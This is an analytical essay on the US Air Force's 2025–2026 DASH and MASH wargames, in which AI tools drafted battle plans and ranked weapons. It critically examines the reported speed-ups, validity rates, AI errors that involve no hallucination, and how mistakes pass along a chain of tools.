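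The comparison with people is also uneven because it appears to set the best AI tool against the operators as a group, who scored 48%. Some operators had much more experience than the airman with two years of training, and the best of them may have done far better than 48%. Even if seven equally skilled crews, each with a true rate of 48%, wrote 20 plans apiece, the highest score among them would average a little over 60% by chance alone. For a fair comparison, the Air Force would have to publish either the best operator's score or the average tool's.

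It can reply that it needs only one good tool and has no reason to buy the average one. That is fair for a buyer, although a buyer would want the second test first. The reply is weaker as an answer to what AI in general could do for battle planning in September 2025, because the seven tools had already been selected. Federal Compass's contract record, *JADPACT GENERATING BATTLE COURSES OF ACTION (GBC) DASH EVENT*, lists a $10,000 purchase order for the event, awarded to the Maryland contractor Rackner on August 27, 2025, with 16 offers received. The record does not link Rackner to any score. If the 16 offers were for places in the trial, the organizers turned down more companies than they accepted, and the tested tools were probably better than the average offer.

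### Why a plan can be wrong without a hallucination

Ohlund told Henley that the absence of observed hallucinations showed that the AI systems were effective. Henley's article loosely defines a hallucination as any incorrect output, so many of the invalid plans would count, including some of the best tool's 3%. Ohlund presumably meant something narrower, such as a tanker or missile that was not in the briefing package.

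How reassuring this is depends on how many outputs the organizers checked. If they found no invented facts in 100 plans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of checks. With 1,000 plans, the limit would be about 0.3%. It also depends on how many of the tools used a language model, which the Air Force has not disclosed, because an ordinary route-finding program can make mistakes but does not invent facts, such as a nonexistent airfield.

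Henley said the developers took steps to reduce the risk, and the 20-page briefing package must have helped. Without such a package, a language model has to produce a missile's range from patterns in its training text, and it may give a plausible number even if that text never contained the right one. If the number is in its input, the model can copy it. Another program can then compare every aircraft, base and range in the plan with the spreadsheets and reject anything that does not match.

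For larger document collections, developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds the passages closest in meaning to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) recommends this method for air force networks with no outside connection and says it reduces hallucination. It also notes that much of the material in air operations consists of maps, diagrams and target photographs, which the software must first turn into searchable descriptions.

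The method works only if the search finds the right passage. In *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026), three Brazilian Air Force fighter pilots rated answers about tactics on a scale of one to five. Every pilot gave all three language models a three on a question about the weaknesses of a fighter doctrine called Fighting Wing. Since changing the model made no difference, the researchers concluded that the passages supplied to the models were probably at fault. The panel was small, but the explanation is plausible. The DASH 3 package was so short that a tool could probably process all of it at once. Search would matter much more on a classified network with thousands of documents.

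A plan can be unworkable even if all its facts are accurate. In the frigate example, a tool might send two pairs of fighters around the island with the missiles but fail to allow for the detour. The aircraft, tanker, island and fuel figures would all be real, and checking them against the spreadsheets would reveal no error, but the frigate would be without cover for 40 minutes. Without inventing any facts, a tool could also assign one tanker to two places at the same time, or interpret the commander's intent in a way the commander would reject.

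Errors of this kind are hard to spot when the rest of the output looks professional. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as air traffic controllers in realistic exchanges with several turns. When the researchers showed the models a sample transcript, eight of the nine produced wording closer to that of a human controller, but the scores from an automated judge did not improve. The researchers concluded that the models "often sound like controllers without making correct decisions". They also found that mistakes built up during a conversation, and that the models did much better when they had the correct record of everything said so far.

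The planning tools in DASH 3 had a different job, and some may have left the fuel and route calculations to conventional software, so they may not have shared this weakness. But the finding makes the missing scoring rules more important. An evaluator might read a fluent plan for the frigate, think it sensible and pass it without recalculating the flying times, which would reveal the gap in cover. If the evaluators mostly just read the plans, the 97% figure partly measures how convincing the plans looked.

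Ohlund did not treat the problem of hallucinations as solved. He told Henley that his team was still refining its systems and remained watchful.

### Plans that a person finishes

Nguyen, the lieutenant who called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", told Henley that building courses of action was difficult and nuanced, and that before the trial she had doubted technology could be part of it. After working with the tools, she found them easy to use and thought they saved time. She said, "The AI didn't replace us", and described the output as a solid starting point.

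Soldiers often call an incomplete but workable plan an "80% solution", so Nguyen's figure is not a measurement and does not contradict the 97%. She may have been describing another company's tool, or valid plans that she still wanted to change. In the second case, passing the evaluators' test would be some way short of satisfying an operator. Her remark is useful evidence about how the tools felt to use, but it comes from one officer in an article by the Air Force's own public affairs staff. Henley reports that other operators' trust in the tools also grew. The Air Force has not reported whether they trusted the good plans more than the bad ones.

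If operators normally finish the plan themselves, the most important result would be how fast and accurate a person is with a tool. Suppose a tool drafts a plan in one minute and an operator takes eight minutes to check and complete it. The total of nine minutes would save 53% of the usual 19, which is good but much less than 90%. If the operator has to rebuild half the plan, the tool may save no time. The effect on quality is just as uncertain, because an operator might fix the few bad plans or spoil some of the good ones.

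The organizers had intended to study this. For the 2024 sprint, the laboratory proposed to vary the software and its screens and measure how much the human-machine team's performance changed from a baseline. The Air Force has released no such figures for DASH 3.

Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and he told Breaking Defense that they could not replace human planners on their own. He told SIGNAL Media that the team had "just grasped the edge" of generating courses of action, which he called "one small portion of the larger apparatus".

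That apparatus includes the 12 other battle management functions in the Transformational Model, and a high score on one function does not mean the whole process would score as high. If software handled all 13 steps in a row, got each one right 97% of the time and never corrected an earlier mistake, only about 67% of the results would be free of error. People could catch some mistakes between steps, but their checks would take time. The time saved is also a smaller share of the full process. If it took two hours to get from first detection to an order, cutting one step from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by 15%.

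## The two earlier 2025 trials, with and without software help

The Air Force did publish a figure for people and software working together in DASH 1, held in April 2025. Henley reported in June that the average decision time fell seven-fold once battle managers had the new tools. DASH 2, in July and August, set a different task. Published figures for the gain in speed range from sixteen-fold to 400-fold. One of the generals involved explained what was wrong with some of the software's plans.

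### The before-and-after design

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with only their existing tools and training, as a baseline. They then faced "similar but not identical" scenarios in which they could use prototypes that programmers had written during the sprint. The assessment team compared the speed and accuracy of the two runs.

DASH 2 had much the same structure. According to the U.S. Department of War, the developers watched crews work without software help, designed and tested their tools over several rounds, and finished with demonstrations that compared human-only with human-machine performance. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes the demonstrations as head-to-head contests, which suggests separate crews. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management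 decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Senior Airman Besner Carranza, one of the operators, talked about both a baseline run and runs with the tools, so at least some people seem to have done both.

Battle managers differ in skill, and in a small trial one or two strong crews on either side could decide the result. Having the same crew work with and without the software reduces this problem, because the crew's skill affects both runs. Changing the scenario between runs prevents the crew from simply repeating its earlier answers, and a tool that handles only the problems its developers watched will do badly.

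The comparison's weakness is that the crews worked without the tools first and with them later. By the second run, they had practiced on an unfamiliar simulation and spent days explaining their job to programmers, both of which can improve performance. The second scenario may also have been easier than the first. In a hypothetical case, a decision takes 14 minutes without the tools and two minutes with them, making the crew seven times as fast. If practice alone would have cut the time to seven minutes, and an easier scenario would have cut it further to 5.6, the tools made the crew only 2.8 times as fast. A harder second scenario would instead hide some of the tools' benefit.

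Researchers usually deal with this problem by having half of the participants use the tool first. The DASH organizers could not do so, because the developers needed to see how crews worked before they could build the tools. The organizers could still have added another run without the tools on the last day, which would have shown how much the crews had improved on their own. They could also have swapped the two scenarios for half of the crews. The Air Force has not reported doing either.

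Even so, the tools very probably did help, because trained people are unlikely to become seven times as fast in two weeks through practice alone. The organizers mainly wanted to know whether the approach was worth pursuing. In *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*, Ohlund told Osborn (2026) that they were asking whether AI was ready, whether companies had tools that warfighters could use soon, and how good the AI was. Zall told DefenseScoop, "We're not professional scientists", though he said the team was trying to apply the scientific method. A rough before-and-after comparison is good enough for questions like Ohlund's, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much time a crew would save in a real control center.

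### DASH 1 and the dilemmas nobody had reached

Four companies and a team of the battle lab's programmers wrote tools for "perceive actionable entity", the step that identifies possible actions. Cannon, who then led the ABMS team, gave Henley the results as an "initial analysis".

A seven-fold drop cuts decision time by about 86%. Cannon gave the seven-fold figure for the human-machine team, so it presumably includes the time a person spent making the decision. That makes it a better guide to real use than the DASH 3 figures.

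Cannon's other two comparisons are about the software's own output, which responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as people did alone and included three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense reported that the number of dilemmas humans were able to address had doubled. That would be a stronger result, because a tool might respond to 40 dilemmas while the person using it has time to act on only 25.

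With the software's help, crews produced three times as many solutions for more than twice as many dilemmas, which is less than one and a half times as many solutions per dilemma. Most of the software's advantage therefore seems to have come from situations that crews without it had not dealt with at all. This could be very useful in a battle, where a launcher nobody has looked at is usually a bigger problem than one with only two plans against it.

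Cannon said the software's errors were "on par with human error", and called this "not bad for a week's worth of coding". The Air Force gave no error rate for either side. If both got 5% of their answers wrong, a commander could rely on the tools for a good deal, but if both got 40% wrong, someone would have to check every answer.

Raft, a Virginia software company that took part, announced that its system StarSage had processed simulated radar, data link, chat and voice feeds, and had identified and responded to hostile formations with a 99% success rate in under two seconds. Raft did not say which trial this was, but the Las Vegas venue and the term "BattleEffects" fit DASH 1. It also did not define success or give the number of formations. Dealing with hostile formations was only part of the task, which included rescue and resupply. The 99% figure is compatible with Cannon's statement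 if people also rarely misjudged hostile formations, or if the other tools made more mistakes. Raft said that it adapted its algorithms during the event in response to operators' comments, so the figure may describe a version already tuned to this scenario.

Henley wrote that the battle managers responded well and needed little training to use the tools, but that the evidence that the tools made them more confident was anecdotal.

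### DASH 2 and the ranked lists of weapons

In DASH 2, six companies and a battle lab team built tools for "match effectors", which means choosing forces or weapons. Lt. Col. Wesley Schultz, the battle lab's director of operations, described the scenario to DefenseScoop as a generic fight between a red and a blue side, in which blue aircraft cross into red territory, drop a bomb or shoot something down, and leave.

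The teams tested their code in 45-minute simulations called "vulnerabilities", or VULs. Carranza said that when an order appeared on the battle managers' system, the tool copied it and ranked the effectors available in the area. The software often gave reasons for its ranking, which made the operators more confident in their choices. The process had taken Carranza's crew about ten minutes in the baseline run. It was much faster with the tools, though Carranza did not give a time.

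Choosing a weapon can take ten minutes because a single order can require several things at once. Capt. Steven Mohan, another battle manager, gave the example of an order that needs a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. Many orders also arrive at the same time, according to Carranza.

The scenario also included Army missile defense batteries, Navy destroyers, space systems and cyber capabilities. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger said that if he needed to get sensors onto something, he would first think of the RC-135, a large reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job better without endangering the aircraft. He did not feel trained to make full use of the other services' systems, and thought this was a reason to have the software.

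Developers often sat next to the battle managers during the simulations and used their comments to improve the tools. Mohan saw steady progress from the first demonstration to the final runs, as the companies learned to "speak the language" of battle management. This is a sensible way to develop software, but by the final runs the developers had adjusted the tools to suit the people using them. A squadron that had never met the developers might have gained less.

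Mohan said the tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognize a specific message, which suggested to him that the Air Force could organize its data better. One company team had trouble combining the various sources into a common layer. The team said companies would produce better tools if the government released the data files with its request for proposals.

### Sixteen-fold, 120-fold or 400-fold

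Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the ABMS team, described the results to reporters at a conference in September 2025. He said staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold difference in speed from these numbers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reported the same remarks but gave the software's time as ten seconds.

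Three weeks earlier, Ohlund had put the difference at only sixteen-fold in a statement to DefenseScoop.

| Source of the figures | People | Software | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, per batch of plans | 16 minutes for three | 8 seconds for ten | 120-fold |
| Claude, per plan | 5 minutes 20 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 400-fold |
| Claude, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine | 16 minutes | 10 seconds | 96-fold |
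| Osborn's headline | 10 minutes | 10 seconds | 60-fold |
| Ohlund | not given | not given | 16-fold |

The 120-fold figure is more meaningful than the 400-fold one for a crew waiting for options. The 400-fold figure comes from dividing each time by the number of plans, so it would grow if the software wrote more plans in the same eight seconds, even if nobody needed them. Claude also seems to have used "course of action" loosely. DASH 2 tested the matching of weapons to targets, so these "plans" were probably simpler than the ones in DASH 3.

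Ohlund's figure is harder to explain. A sixteen-fold reduction from 16 minutes leaves one minute, and from Carranza's ten minutes it leaves about 38 seconds. Both are well above the eight or ten seconds the tools needed. The extra time might come from a person reading the list and choosing from it, but Ohlund said the machines "made recommendations sixteen-fold faster", which seems to describe the software alone. He may have averaged over slow and fast tools, or compared them with a shorter human task. A tool that takes ten seconds is sixteen times as fast as a person who takes two minutes and 40 seconds. Somebody may also have confused sixteen minutes with sixteen-fold. The U.S. Department of War's article of September 19 put the tools' time at under ten seconds and did not repeat Ohlund's multiple.

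The numbers of options don't match either. Ohlund reported a thirty-fold increase, while Claude's ten plans against three is a 3.3-fold increase. Tools from two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A crew that wrote three plans every 16 minutes would finish about 11 in an hour, so each tool would have produced more than 500 times as many. Claude may have been counting only the options at the top of a list, or describing a different tool. Ohlund's figure may be for a typical tool, or may compare the software with several crews combined. The Air Force has not released the counts needed to explain the differences.

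Breaking Defense called the DASH 2 result radically faster than the seven-fold gain in DASH 1, but the DASH 1 figure measures how quickly people made decisions with software, while the DASH 2 figure measures how quickly software produced options. If a crew in DASH 2 received its list after eight seconds and then took two minutes to choose, the whole decision would take two minutes and eight seconds instead of 16 minutes. That would be a 7.5-fold improvement, even though the tool works 120 times as fast as people. Almost all of the remaining time would be spent by the crew choosing, so making the software faster would hardly help.

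### An infrared weapon in cloudy weather

Claude told reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that assigns an infrared-guided weapon to a target in cloudy weather. Such a weapon finds its target by detecting the target's heat, which thick cloud can block. The plan could therefore fail even if it had the right target, an available aircraft and a powerful enough weapon.

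To avoid this mistake, a tool has to account for how the weapon is guided, the weather over the target and how that weather affects the guidance. Claude said that developers have to make sure an algorithm includes all the right factors, and that two weeks was too short to build in all the checks. The simulation may also have contributed to the error. According to Henley, it did not fully include weather, as in DASH 3. If the tool never received data about the cloud, better code alone could not have prevented the error.

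This mistake requires no invented facts, although The War Zone's headline calls such mistakes hallucinations. David Ware, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine another example of error without hallucination: a targeting model may be biased toward the historical data it was trained on.

Claude described the errors as subtle, so they take more work to catch than a plan that sends tanks on an air mission. To reject the infrared weapon, a battle manager has to know or look up its guidance system, check the weather over the target, and then do the same for the next option on the list. This is especially difficult with equipment from other services. Mucheberger valued the software because it could suggest systems he would not have thought of, but he also knows the least about the limits of those systems.

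Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, recommended starting with narrow tasks, because people still have a fairly good sense of what the answer should be and can check the software's work. Matching weapons to targets is narrow compared with running a whole battle, but it may already be too broad for one person's intuition when the options include Army, Navy, space and cyber systems.

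### Thirty times as many options

Both Ohlund and the U.S. Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as people. This is impressive for two weeks' work, but at equal error rates, thirty times as many options means thirty times as many bad ones. If 30% of options are bad, a crew that writes ten has seven good ones and three bad ones, while a tool that writes 300 has 210 good ones and 90 bad ones. The crew has more to choose from with the tool, but checking all 300 options at five seconds each would take 25 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people took to write three plans of their own.

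The ranking matters because nobody would read the whole list. The 90 bad options do little harm if they are all near the bottom. But if the tool ignores cloud, for example, infrared weapons may fill the first several places, and a battle manager who rejects the first one may pick another with the same fault. Ohlund told Osborn that the DASH trials grew out of a concern that operators would receive more information than they could absorb. Three hundred options per problem would add to that burden unless the battle manager could trust the top of the list.

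One company's result suggests that many errors have a common cause. About 70% of its recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%. One flaw was therefore responsible for roughly two-thirds or more of the company's invalid recommendations.

This is encouraging for developers, because fixing one such flaw can remove hundreds of errors at once, while a squadron would have to retrain its people one by one. Until someone finds the flaw, though, the tool will repeat the mistake whenever the same conditions occur. The figure of more than 90% is an estimate of what the tool would have scored. A new test would have shown whether the fix worked on fresh problems and whether it caused new errors.

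### The official article and the general's account

The official article on DASH 2 came out a few days before Claude spoke. In it, Zall said the trial had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical", and Ohlund said that so many options would let commanders carry out several kill chains at once. The War Zone contrasted this enthusiasm with Claude's more measured view that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

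The two accounts are consistent. Software can be as accurate as people and still produce unworkable plans, because people produce them too. The official article also mentions the tool with 70% valid recommendations, but it gives no example of an error and no error rate for the human crews. Readers learn that the software matched people, but not how good either was. Claude's cloud example is more useful to someone deciding which plans to check and what to look for.

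Claude belonged to the team that ran the trial, and after sitting at a battle manager's screen he thought that a good human-machine team could be very valuable. He expected later versions to account for factors such as weather, and told Breaking Defense that a system for real use would need more than two weeks of coding. Some companies were already getting more time, because many from DASH 2 had continued into DASH 3, Claude told The War Zone. The developers of the best DASH 3 tool, which reached 97% valid plans, may therefore already have had a full sprint's experience with the Air Force's data and battle managers.

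## The 2026 trials that linked several tools together

Each of the 2025 trials tested a single step of battle management. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the same three steps into one workflow at the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Another DASH that summer again tested a single function. The Air Force has released far fewer figures about these two events than about DASH 3.

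### How an error passes from one tool to the next

In MASH, one tool recommended actions against an object, another ranked forces and weapons for each action, and another built plans around the matches. Suppose the tool that recommends actions mistakes a fuel truck for the missile launcher in the earlier example. The matching tool then correctly ranks two fighters first, and the planning tool correctly assigns them a tanker and a jamming aircraft. A battle manager who checks the finished plan will find that the fighters have enough fuel and a safe route, and may never look at the drone picture again.

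A smaller error can do as much harm. The launcher will reach a village in 25 minutes, but the tool might estimate 45. The matching tool could then choose a cruise missile from a distant ship, which puts no crew at risk but takes 40 minutes to arrive, by which time the launcher would be in the village.

In a hypothetical chain of three tools, each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent. The whole chain is then right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). It fails on about one problem in seven, compared with one in 20 for a single tool.

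Real errors may well not be independent. The chain is right 95% of the time if all three tools fail on exactly the same problems, but only 85% of the time if they never fail on the same problem. Some overlap is likely, because the tools may read the same wrong spreadsheet entry or use the same language model, and a confusing situation is hard for any program. Overlap improves the chain's score but makes errors harder to notice, because the tools' outputs agree. A later tool can sometimes catch an earlier mistake, for example when no weapon can reach the launcher's supposed location.

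Linking the tools can also make each one less accurate. A tool tested alone may receive clean input in the format its developers expected. If messy input from another company's software cuts the accuracy of the matching and planning tools to 90% each, the chain is right only 77% of the time.

The tools also pass on ranked lists, so a correct action in second place still reaches the matching tool, and the right plan may appear further down the final list. But four actions with five matches each and three plans per match produce 60 plans for one truck, and all 60 are wrong if the truck carries fuel.

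### Seven teams and an orchestrator

The U.S. Air Force's *Call 01 MASH* (2026) tentatively scheduled MASH for May 4 to 15 at the Howard Hughes Operations Center, where DASH 3 had taken place. Six company teams and the battle lab's engineers took part, and observers came from four allied nations. Henley writes that MASH brought together software from the first three DASH trials.

The Air Force Research Laboratory connected the tools with an "orchestrator", a program that passes data between tools from different companies. Ohlund said it let them exchange data, metadata and ontologies. Metadata are labels on the data, such as the time of a report, and an ontology is an agreed list of the kinds of things the data describe and how they relate. Without such a list, one company might use "tanker" for an aircraft that refuels fighters and another for a ship that carries oil. The orchestrator can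 make sure both use the word the same way, but a correctly formatted message can still be wrong, for example by identifying a fuel truck as a missile launcher.

The laboratory also gave the operators the same screen whichever company's software was running behind it. This makes comparisons fairer, because a tool can't outperform another just by having a better display.

According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, every simulation used a chain of three tools, each built by a different team for a different function. If the seven teams were split two, two and three across the functions, 12 chains were possible (2 × 2 × 3). If every team built a tool for every function, 210 were possible (7 × 6 × 5). The Air Force has not explained how it divided the work or how many chains it tried. Even 12 would be a lot to test properly in two weeks, since each chain should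 face several different problems.

When a chain produces a bad plan, the organizers also need to find out which tool caused it. They could replace one tool's output with a correct answer from experts and rerun the rest of the chain. If the plans for the truck become sound once an expert has labeled it correctly, the planning tool was not at fault. The published accounts do not mention such a test.

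### The crews in MASH

Space Force members, called Guardians, served in the crews for the first time. First Lt. Abby Warner, who works in electromagnetic warfare, told Henley that air crews' focus on tempo and on quickly revising courses of action matched what the Space Force needs. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the two services work over different timelines and distances but both need fast, coordinated decisions.

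The best-known result of MASH is one officer's account. Capt. Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said in Henley's article that the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but completed "five or six" in that time with the tool. That is about eight to 12 minutes per tasking.

Sochia's estimate is one of the more believable figures in the series because it includes the work people still did and is close to the seven-fold gain in DASH 1. But Sochia was comparing two different weeks, and the team had practiced in between. Sochia also called the tool's options accurate without giving an error rate. Henley does not define a "tasking" or report whether other crews had the same experience.

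Elizabeth Frost, who led MASH for the research laboratory, told Henley that the volume and quality of the courses of action rose remarkably in the second week. The tools probably did improve, because the developers sat behind the operators and changed their software in response to complaints. But the operators were also supposed to act as "expert evaluators". After a week of asking for changes, they would have known the tools' faults well, but they may have been generous judges of software they had helped to shape. Outside evaluators could have scored the same plans without knowing which week they came from.

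In a DefenseScoop article published on July 2, Ohlund said that "the data analysis is ongoing" and that early trends resembled the earlier successes, with much faster decisions. By early December, more than six months after MASH, the Air Force appears not to have published validity scores like those of DASH 3, which it had released after about three and a half months. Analyzing a chain of tools is more complicated, so the delay need not mean that the results were bad. But without those scores, nobody outside the program can tell whether the finished plans were closer to 97% valid or 77%.

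Henley nevertheless writes that MASH validated the Transformational Model. The event showed that software from competing companies can pass data through three of the model's functions, which is an engineering achievement. To show that the model divides the work well, the organizers would need to compare it with an alternative, such as one program that goes straight from sensor reports to a plan. Such a program would not lose information in handovers, but its mistakes might be harder to trace.

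### The July trial and problems without a perfect answer

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) tentatively set the next trial for July 13 to 23. It asked for software to perform one function, "posture and sustain assets", which presumably means putting forces in the right places and keeping them supplied. The tools had to find gaps in what was available, weigh trade-offs and assess how the enemy might respond. The laboratory used its orchestrator again, this time to test competing tools for the same function.

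*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026), the official account, came out on September 8. A Guardian led the crew, which worked alongside Air Force battle managers. One of the Guardians, Maj. Erik Murdock, said the two services' decision-making challenges were "identical", and Frost said the data and observations supported this. The claim is plausible for the mental work, since both kinds of operator have to sort a lot of data under time pressure, but they need different knowledge. Ohlund had used unfamiliar space and sea problems to make DASH 3 hard for air crews, which would not have worked if experience carried over completely.

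The laboratory's software measured baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, and showed the results to operators and developers in real time. Ryan Hilliard of the laboratory told Henley that they could see "process execution metrics" for each trial, which probably include how long each step took. A developer who immediately sees that a crew lost four minutes on one screen can fix the problem that afternoon. The risk is that developers will focus on improving whatever the software measures, and time is much easier to measure than the quality of a decision.

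The battle lab's scenario also changed the rules of engagement during the runs. If headquarters doubles the minimum distance between a strike and a village, a plan that was valid five minutes earlier may break the new rules, and the software has to find and withdraw every affected plan. In DASH 3 the leading company had translated the written instructions into a form its program could use, but a change in the middle of a run leaves no time for this. The July trial could therefore have tested one of the main doubts about the DASH 3 result, but Henley does not explain whether the tools read the new rules themselves or a person entered them.

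Ohlund said the July experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices, and that crews faced problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are hard to score, as an invented example shows. A commander has one air defense battery and two bases, one with 20 aircraft and one with ten. The enemy can attack only one base and will destroy every aircraft there unless the battery is defending it.

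| | Enemy attacks the large base | Enemy attacks the small base |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at the large base | 0 aircraft lost | 10 aircraft lost |
| Battery at the small base | 20 aircraft lost | 0 aircraft lost |

The commander can do better by choosing at random which base to defend than by always defending the large one. An enemy who expects the battery to be at the large base will attack the small one and destroy ten aircraft. If the battery is at the large base with probability *p*, an attack there destroys 20(1 − *p*) aircraft on average, and an attack on the small base destroys 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds, and the average loss is then about 6.7 aircraft wherever the enemy attacks.

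The best strategy therefore puts the battery at the small base a third of the time. An evaluator who saw only a plan with the battery there might well mark it invalid. For problems like this, the organizers would have to judge a tool over many runs against an opponent who adapts, and they would learn little from the percentage of valid plans.

The result would also depend on who played the enemy. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports on a talk by Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Department of the Air Force's Integrated Capabilities Office. Niewood, who was not discussing DASH, said on November 30 that the department plans to use the same AI tools for both sides in future wargames, but warned that adversaries "may think differently than we do". A planning tool that practices against a copy of itself could learn to beat American habits. Niewood also said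 the service does not really know how to include the fog of war, or the confusion and missing information of real combat, even for its own side.

Henley's article on the July trial gives no speed-up, error rate or number of runs. DefenseScoop had reported that the organizers would keep holding wargames through the rest of 2026 and hoped to invite all the military services.

### Replacing one company's tool with a better one

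The trials are also supposed to change how the Air Force buys software. During a trial, officers and developers learn what a tool must do, and the service turns this into product requirements. For example, the mistake with an infrared weapon in DASH 2 could lead to a requirement that any matching tool account for cloud over the target. In the July call, the laboratory made clear that it wanted to evaluate software and was not buying a finished product. Each award was at most $36,000, enough to take part in a two-week trial but not for much development, and the total of about $216,000 would fund six companies at the maximum.

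The government owns the orchestrator, the software that connects the tools. A contractor that owned it could make it expensive or impossible to add rival tools later. Kevin McFarland of the research laboratory told Henley, "We are no longer locked into a single vendor's closed architecture." Ohlund wants the government to be able to pick the best tool for each function as the tools improve. The laboratory issues these calls under a standing invitation, Air Force Research Laboratory's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), which runs until February 2029, so a company that does badly in one trial has time to try again.

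Replacing a tool is harder when it is part of a chain. A new matching tool might beat the old one when tested alone, but list only its three best options where the old one listed ten. If the planning tool had used the seventh or eighth option when a tanker was not available, the final plans could get worse. The Air Force would have to retest the whole chain after every replacement or large update.

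Trials like these may soon have more influence on purchasing. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* proposes using experiments and demonstrations in place of long studies that compare possible purchases. This is reasonable because software can be out of date before a study of it is finished. But a demonstration can replace a study only if buyers learn how often each tool fails and under what conditions. The Air Force may have such data for MASH and the July trial, but companies that did not take part can't see the results they would have to beat.

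### From the trial room to a classified network

The organizers planned from the start for proven tools to move to classified networks, but Henley does not mention any tool from the trials that has moved. Col. Rowland Cardoni described planning for such a move when he said that work with the laboratory had let the acquisition staff "project transition opportunities".

Companies in the July trial already had to assess their own cybersecurity at a basic level, fill in a questionnaire about their security practices and meet citizenship requirements. The Air Force Research Laboratory also reviewed their key staff for undue foreign influence and could turn down a company on those grounds. The later version of the laboratory's call required companies to bring their own computers. A secret network would further require approved hardware, staff with security clearances and a strict review of the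 code. Replacing tools often, which is the main attraction of the modular design, would mean frequent reviews unless the Air Force finds a way to approve a small change without repeating the whole process.

The tools would also have to work with a far larger system, the DAF Battle Network, which connects about 50 established programs, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *About the DAF BATTLE NETWORK*. An official quoted in the center's *Warfighting acquisition transformation to bolster DAF BATTLE NETWORK delivery* said two key questions were whether the service can share its data and whether it has the networks to move them. Ohlund told Host in July that moving data from sensors to operators still needed improvement. In the launcher example, a drone report that arrives ten minutes late leaves only five of the 15 minutes available for planning, no matter how fast the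 three tools work.

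## Other experiments in which AI writes military plans

Neither the Air Force nor the companies have published much about how the DASH tools turn a briefing package into a plan. Other researchers have described similar tools in detail and tested them, usually in much simpler battles.

### From a commander's sentence to a ranked list

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that divides the job among several programs, some of them built on language models. The team, at Zhengzhou University in China, tested it on air attacks against a defended command center.

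The tool first turns the commander's intent into conditions it can check. For example, "Keep fighters over the frigate until the tug has it in tow" becomes a requirement that at least one fighter be above the ship at all times for the next seven hours. The tool also loads the positions, fuel and weapons of both sides. It then searches for routes, keeps the most promising ones and runs a quick simulation of each to estimate the chance of success, the losses and the time needed.

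A language model uses these estimates to write a full plan with a time for every takeoff, refueling and shot. Suppose the plan sends two pairs of fighters straight past the island where the missiles are. An ordinary program checks the plan against a list of hard limits, finds that the route breaks one, and returns that specific error to the model. The second draft sends the fighters around the island, but the program now finds 40 minutes without cover. The third draft adds another pair of fighters and passes.

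The checker enforces only the rules people have written, so without a rule about infrared weapons and cloud, it would pass the faulty plan from DASH 2.

Next, the tool plays each plan out in a simulation, many times over because chance affects every battle. In Huang and colleagues' simulator, a weapon with maximum range *R* hits a target at distance *d* with probability

*p* = *p*₀(*α* + *β*(1 − *d*/*R*)), where *α* + *β* = 1,

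and never hits beyond *R*. With invented values of 80% for *p*₀ and 0.6 for *α*, a missile hits 64% of the time at half its range and 48% at the limit. A route along the edge of the island's missile range is therefore safer than one through the middle, but not safe.

Finally, the tool ranks the plans by the score *λ*₁*S* − *λ*₂*C* − *λ*₃*D*, where *S* is the success rate, *C* measures losses and ammunition used, and *D* measures how far the aircraft strayed from their planned routes. Suppose one plan has an *S* of 0.9 and a *C* of 0.4, and another has an *S* of 0.8 and a *C* of 0.1. With *D* left out and *λ*₁ set to 1, the first plan scores higher if *λ*₂ is 0.2 (0.82 to 0.78) but lower if *λ*₂ is 0.5 (0.70 to 0.75). Choosing *λ*₂ means deciding how many aircraft the mission is worth, and a commander who sees only the ranked list may not know that a programmer has already made that choice.

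### Older methods

Planning software existed long before language models. In mathematical optimization, a programmer writes the problem as equations. To assign aircraft to tasks, let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if aircraft *i* takes task *j* and 0 otherwise, and let *c*ᵢⱼ be a score for the fuel and risk involved. The software looks for the assignment with the lowest total score, Σ *c*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, that gives each task one aircraft and each aircraft at most one task. Ten aircraft and ten tasks allow 3,628,800 assignments, but a good solver finds the lowest total without trying them all and can prove that no other assignment has a lower one.

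A language model's plan comes with no such proof. But someone must first write down every cost and rule for the solver, which is hard to do for an instruction such as "avoid strikes near villages".

In reinforcement learning, a program plays a simulated battle repeatedly and gradually favors the actions that earn the most points. It can find tactics that nobody programmed. Huang and colleagues point out that the trained program is closely tied to its training simulation, so it may perform badly with a new weapon or a different deployment.

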